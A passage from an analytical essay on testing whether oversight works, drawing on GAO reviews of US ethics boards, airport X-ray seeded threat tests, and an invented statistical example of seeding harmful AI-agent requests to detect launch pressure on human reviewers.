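The test is better evidence of careless review than of dependence on clients. Coast depended on review fees, but so did the boards that objected. To find out whether money affected the verdict, the investigators would have had to send the same board similar studies from a valuable client and from a stranger. They also tested only three boards, and picked ones that asked for less paperwork at the start. Even if they had picked the boards at random, one approval in three would be compatible with a true approval rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

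HHS officials told the investigators that closer checks on registrations would not be worthwhile even with more staff. According to the GAO, the department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) later stated on its website that registration does not mean it has judged a board competent. This made the register less misleading but did not help identify careless boards.

### Inspecting 2,300 boards

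In 2023, the GAO again examined federal supervision of the boards and found that inspectors rarely visited most of them. OHRP, which oversees boards that review research conducted or funded by HHS, aimed for three to four routine inspections a year. At four a year, it would need about 410 years to visit each of the 1,641 organisations it oversees. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, reaching roughly 13% of its organisations annually.

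OHRP's inspections are more thorough than the FDA's. OHRP sends eight to ten people, who read the files of 30 to 50 studies and watch the board meet. The FDA may send a single inspector, who examines up to three studies. OHRP found that the board had broken a rule in just over half of its routine inspections, while the FDA put only 4% of its inspections in its most serious category. These figures measure different things, but an inspector who reads three files will probably miss a lot.

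Inaccurate data made it harder to choose which boards to inspect. Both agencies consider how many studies a board reviews, but OHRP does not verify the numbers that boards report. One organisation with eight boards reported their combined number of studies as the figure for each board.

Even a thorough inspection mainly checks whether a board follows the regulations. In its warning letters, the FDA most often cited inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, but a board can keep excellent minutes even if it is afraid of its university's president. Neither agency had assessed whether board review protects people, which is hard to measure partly because investigators and sponsors also protect them. The GAO listed some substitutes for measuring this directly, such as sending boards mock studies or having outside experts audit their meetings, but hardly anyone had adopted them.

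### The federal response since 2023

HHS accepted the GAO's four recommendations, which included that each agency assess annually whether it inspects enough boards. An advisory committee of outside experts, SACHRP (2023), recommended more money for inspections and for research on how to measure a board's effectiveness. It acknowledged that inspections, accreditation and training are only proxies for effectiveness.

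The FDA did the most. It found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it had selected for inspection in 2023 and 2024. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. Doing the same for every board would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, three times what it can manage now. As of May 2026, the GAO still listed all four recommendations as open, two partly addressed, though its latest entries were from mid-2024.

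OHRP has since lost much of its capacity. HHS ended the advisory committee on 31 March 2025, according to OHRP's *SACHRP Committee* page. *Outrage of the Month* (Steinbrook, 2025), published by the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that OHRP had about 10 staff by that spring and needed about 40 to be fully staffed. In July, HHS dismissed OHRP's director, Molly Klote, after she had spent six months in the post, as part of job cuts across the government, according to *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025).

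OHRP's *DCO Activity Data* show that it had ten compliance cases open in the last quarter of 2024 and three a year later, none of them routine. Over the same period, the complaints it received about research on human beings rose from 25 a quarter to 47. OHRP can settle a complaint without opening a case, so some of the decline may be harmless. But one serious case can take up most of a small office's time. In an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Lisa Buchanan, a former head of OHRP's compliance division, said that an investigation of the New York State Psychiatric Institute took "probably 60-70%" of the division's time.

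HHS is also considering changes to the Common Rule, the regulations on human research that many federal agencies share, to reduce the burden on boards and researchers while upholding protections.

### False threats in airport X-rays

The GAO's undercover test took more than a year and produced three results. Airports run a similar kind of test continuously. Software called threat image projection runs seeded tests by occasionally adding a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who sees the threat presses a button, and a message then reveals that it was artificial. A screener who misses it also gets a message.

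In 2005, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger studied whether airports could use the results to judge individual screeners. They concluded that an airport has to combine many results for each person, use a large, representative library of threats, and allow for how hard each image is. A score based on four images from one week would mostly reflect luck. A knife lying flat in a half-empty bag is also much easier to spot than one seen edge-on behind a laptop.

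Seeded tests may also make people more alert. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that newly trained US airport screeners also missed more threats when threats were rare. Reviewers of AI actions face the same problem, because nearly everything they see is harmless. Seeding bad cases makes them less rare, which is a benefit in itself, but the catch rate measured during seeding will be too optimistic for any period when the seeding stops.

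Good results on inserted images do not guarantee that a checkpoint works. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had got banned items past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of people, which the software does not test. Who runs a test also matters. The GAO reported in 2016 that screeners had done worse in covert tests run by an outside contractor than in those run by staff at their own airports.

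### Forty bad actions in quiet weeks and forty before launches

Airports mostly use inserted images to measure screeners' attention and skill. A company could use similar tests to look for pressure on its reviewers, by comparing how the same reviewers perform when a refusal would cause little disruption and when it would cause a lot.

In an invented example, a company employs people to approve or refuse its AI agents' actions. A testing team outside the product group writes 80 requests that any competent reviewer should refuse, such as one to delete the only backup of a customer's records. The system blocks these actions even if a reviewer approves them. The team randomly assigns 40 of the requests to quiet weeks and 40 to the days just before product launches. Reviewers know that the company runs such tests but not when.

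In the quiet weeks they refuse 36 of the 40 (90%). Before launches they refuse 22 (55%). The gap is 35 percentage points, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval of

0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 40 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 40) = 0.35 ± 0.18,

or roughly 17 to 53 points. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation. The lottery makes it unlikely that the requests before launches just happened to be harder. And since reviewers refused 90% in the quiet weeks, they can evidently recognise most of these requests as bad. Something about the period before a launch makes them let through 45% of bad actions instead of 10%.

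The formula assumes that the 80 results are independent, which is optimistic. If the 40 pre-launch requests came before only four launches, one unusually chaotic launch could account for much of the gap. With ten requests in each launch or quiet period, and a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same period, the interval widens to about 10 to 60 points, which would still be worrying. Smaller effects are much harder to detect. If reviewers had refused 32 of the pre-launch requests instead of 22, the interval would include zero, and the company would need about 200 requests in each period to have a good chance of detecting a gap of that size.

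The experiment cannot show which pressure is affecting reviewers. Managers may be pressing them to approve, or reviewers may have twice as many cases and no time to read them. Reviewers may also own shares and want the launch to succeed, or assume that someone else has checked everything by then. These problems need different remedies but would produce the same figures.

Seeding harmless requests as well would narrow down the cause. The psychologist Markus Langer and colleagues have proposed analysing AI oversight with signal detection theory, which is a way to measure separately how well people tell good cases from bad ones and how readily they object. Suppose reviewers refuse 4 of 40 harmless requests in quiet weeks. If they refuse only 1 of 40 before launches, they have become more reluctant to refuse anything. If they refuse 10, they are getting worse at telling harmless requests from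 harmful ones, which suggests haste or fatigue. To test this, the company could keep the workload normal before half of the launches and see whether the gap between launches and quiet weeks closes. Reluctance to refuse could come from a manager's hints or from the reviewer's own hopes for the product, and probably only interviews or messages would show which.

The comparison also would not detect constant pressure, because if reviewers refuse 55% of bad requests all year, the cause could be either fear or poor training.

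Seeded tests suit people who judge hundreds of small actions. A release committee makes too few decisions for them, and its members would notice if a flagship model were fictitious. The committee could work through a mock case, as the GAO suggested for ethics boards, but the members would know that no launch depended on their answer, so the exercise would test their skill without the pressure of a real decision.

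### Other measures and how to game them

A company can also look in its ordinary records for signs of pressure on reviewers, though managers can easily distort each measure once they know someone is watching it.

| Measure | What it may reveal | How managers could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals overruled | Managers who do not accept a refusal | Persuade the reviewer to withdraw the refusal before anyone records it |
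| Decisions changed after a challenge | Reviewers who give way | Make the challenge in conversation and leave no record |
| Time per case | Reviewers who have no time to look | Have reviewers keep easy cases open longer to raise the average |
| Staff turnover after refusals | Retaliation | Wait a few months, or call the transfer a reorganisation |
| Confidential surveys on pressure | Threats and hints that leave no trace in the records | Let staff know that bad scores will hurt the team |

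None of these figures means much alone. If managers never overrule a refusal, the company may respect its reviewers, or the reviewers may never refuse anything a manager wants. Changed decisions can be a good sign, because a reviewer who learns something new ought to reconsider. The checker should read the file to see whether the challenge contained any new evidence. If reviewers often switched to approval after a manager only repeated the launch date, that would be fairly strong evidence of pressure.

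Turnover needs a comparison group, and the numbers will usually be small. Suppose 6 of 20 reviewers who blocked something important leave within a year, as do 6 of 60 who did not. The rates are 30% and 10%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 41 points, which includes zero. Even a real difference could have a cause other than retaliation, since people who are willing to refuse may also be more willing to change jobs.

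Surveys can pick up pressure that nobody wrote down, as Boeing's did among its certification staff. But in a team of five, a manager can often guess who complained, and the people who felt the most pressure may already have left. An outside body could collect the answers and report only on groups large enough to hide individuals.

Several measures are harder to game than one, because distorting one tends to disturb another. If managers start persuading reviewers to withdraw refusals, fewer refusals will be overruled, but reviewers will change more of their decisions. It also helps if nobody's bonus depends on any of the figures.

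### Testing oversight against the law

When the EU AI Act's duties on human oversight begin to apply, regulators will have to decide whether a company has met them. In a 2025 paper on testing for compliance with such requirements, Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum describe a dilemma. A regulator can use a checklist to confirm that there is a stop button, that the reviewer has been trained, and that a document gives them authority. This is cheap, but a company could pass even if its reviewers catch no errors. Or the regulator can require an experiment to test whether the reviewers catch errors. This is far more informative, but it is expensive and the result may apply only to one workplace.

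An experiment's results also go out of date. A new version of the AI system may make different mistakes, and a new manager may double the caseload. The law does not specify how often a company should repeat the test or what score counts as a pass. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but it sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch.

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe. They distinguish three levels, each more demanding than the last: people take over when the system fails, people detect its errors, and people and the system together do better than either would alone. They write that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood.

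Reduced harm is the right goal, but it is often impossible to measure directly. A company that expects one serious accident every ten years would need many decades of accident records to tell whether its reviewers had halved the risk. Seeded tests measure the second level, error detection, which is a reasonable substitute when the seeded errors resemble real ones. They are weakest for failures nobody has imagined, because nobody can seed those.

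A regulator could combine the two approaches, with a checklist for every company and experiments where errors would do the most damage. Experiments on the effect of pressure would have to take place in the real workplace at a busy time, because volunteers in a laboratory aren't under pressure to avoid delaying a launch.

### Who inspects the inspectors

The people who run the seeded tests or read the surveys also have an employer and a budget, so someone needs to check their work too. These layers of checking could in principle continue forever, but each can be much smaller than the one before. If one team rechecks 10% of 5,000 decisions and a second team rechecks 10% of the first team's work, the second team examines only 50 decisions. The colleges that re-measured pollution in Gujarat were one such layer.

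Extra layers of oversight do little if the same people control all of them. At HHS, OHRP inspected the boards, an advisory committee advised OHRP, and the department's inspector general examined OHRP in 2017. The inspector general concluded that OHRP generally did its compliance work independently but that changes would strengthen its independence. According to the GAO, the inspector general recommended, among other things, that the department consider whether OHRP had enough resources. In the first seven months of 2025, the Trump administration removed the inspector general, ended the committee, cut OHRP's staff and dismissed its director. These actions were part of much wider cuts and removals, and need not have been aimed at research oversight. But all of the layers depended on the executive branch, so one administration could weaken them all within months.

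The GAO works for Congress, so it was outside that chain and could report publicly on HHS's failings, but it could not make the department fix them.

An AI company's internal checks could all fail in the same way if the reviewers, the team that tests them and the auditors who check that team all report to the same chief executive. An outside evaluator could keep a small set of seeded cases that the company hasn't seen, and publish the reviewers' results on them beside the company's figures. If the reviewers refused 90% of the company's bad cases but only 60% of the evaluator's, readers would have reason to ask whether the company's test was too easy.
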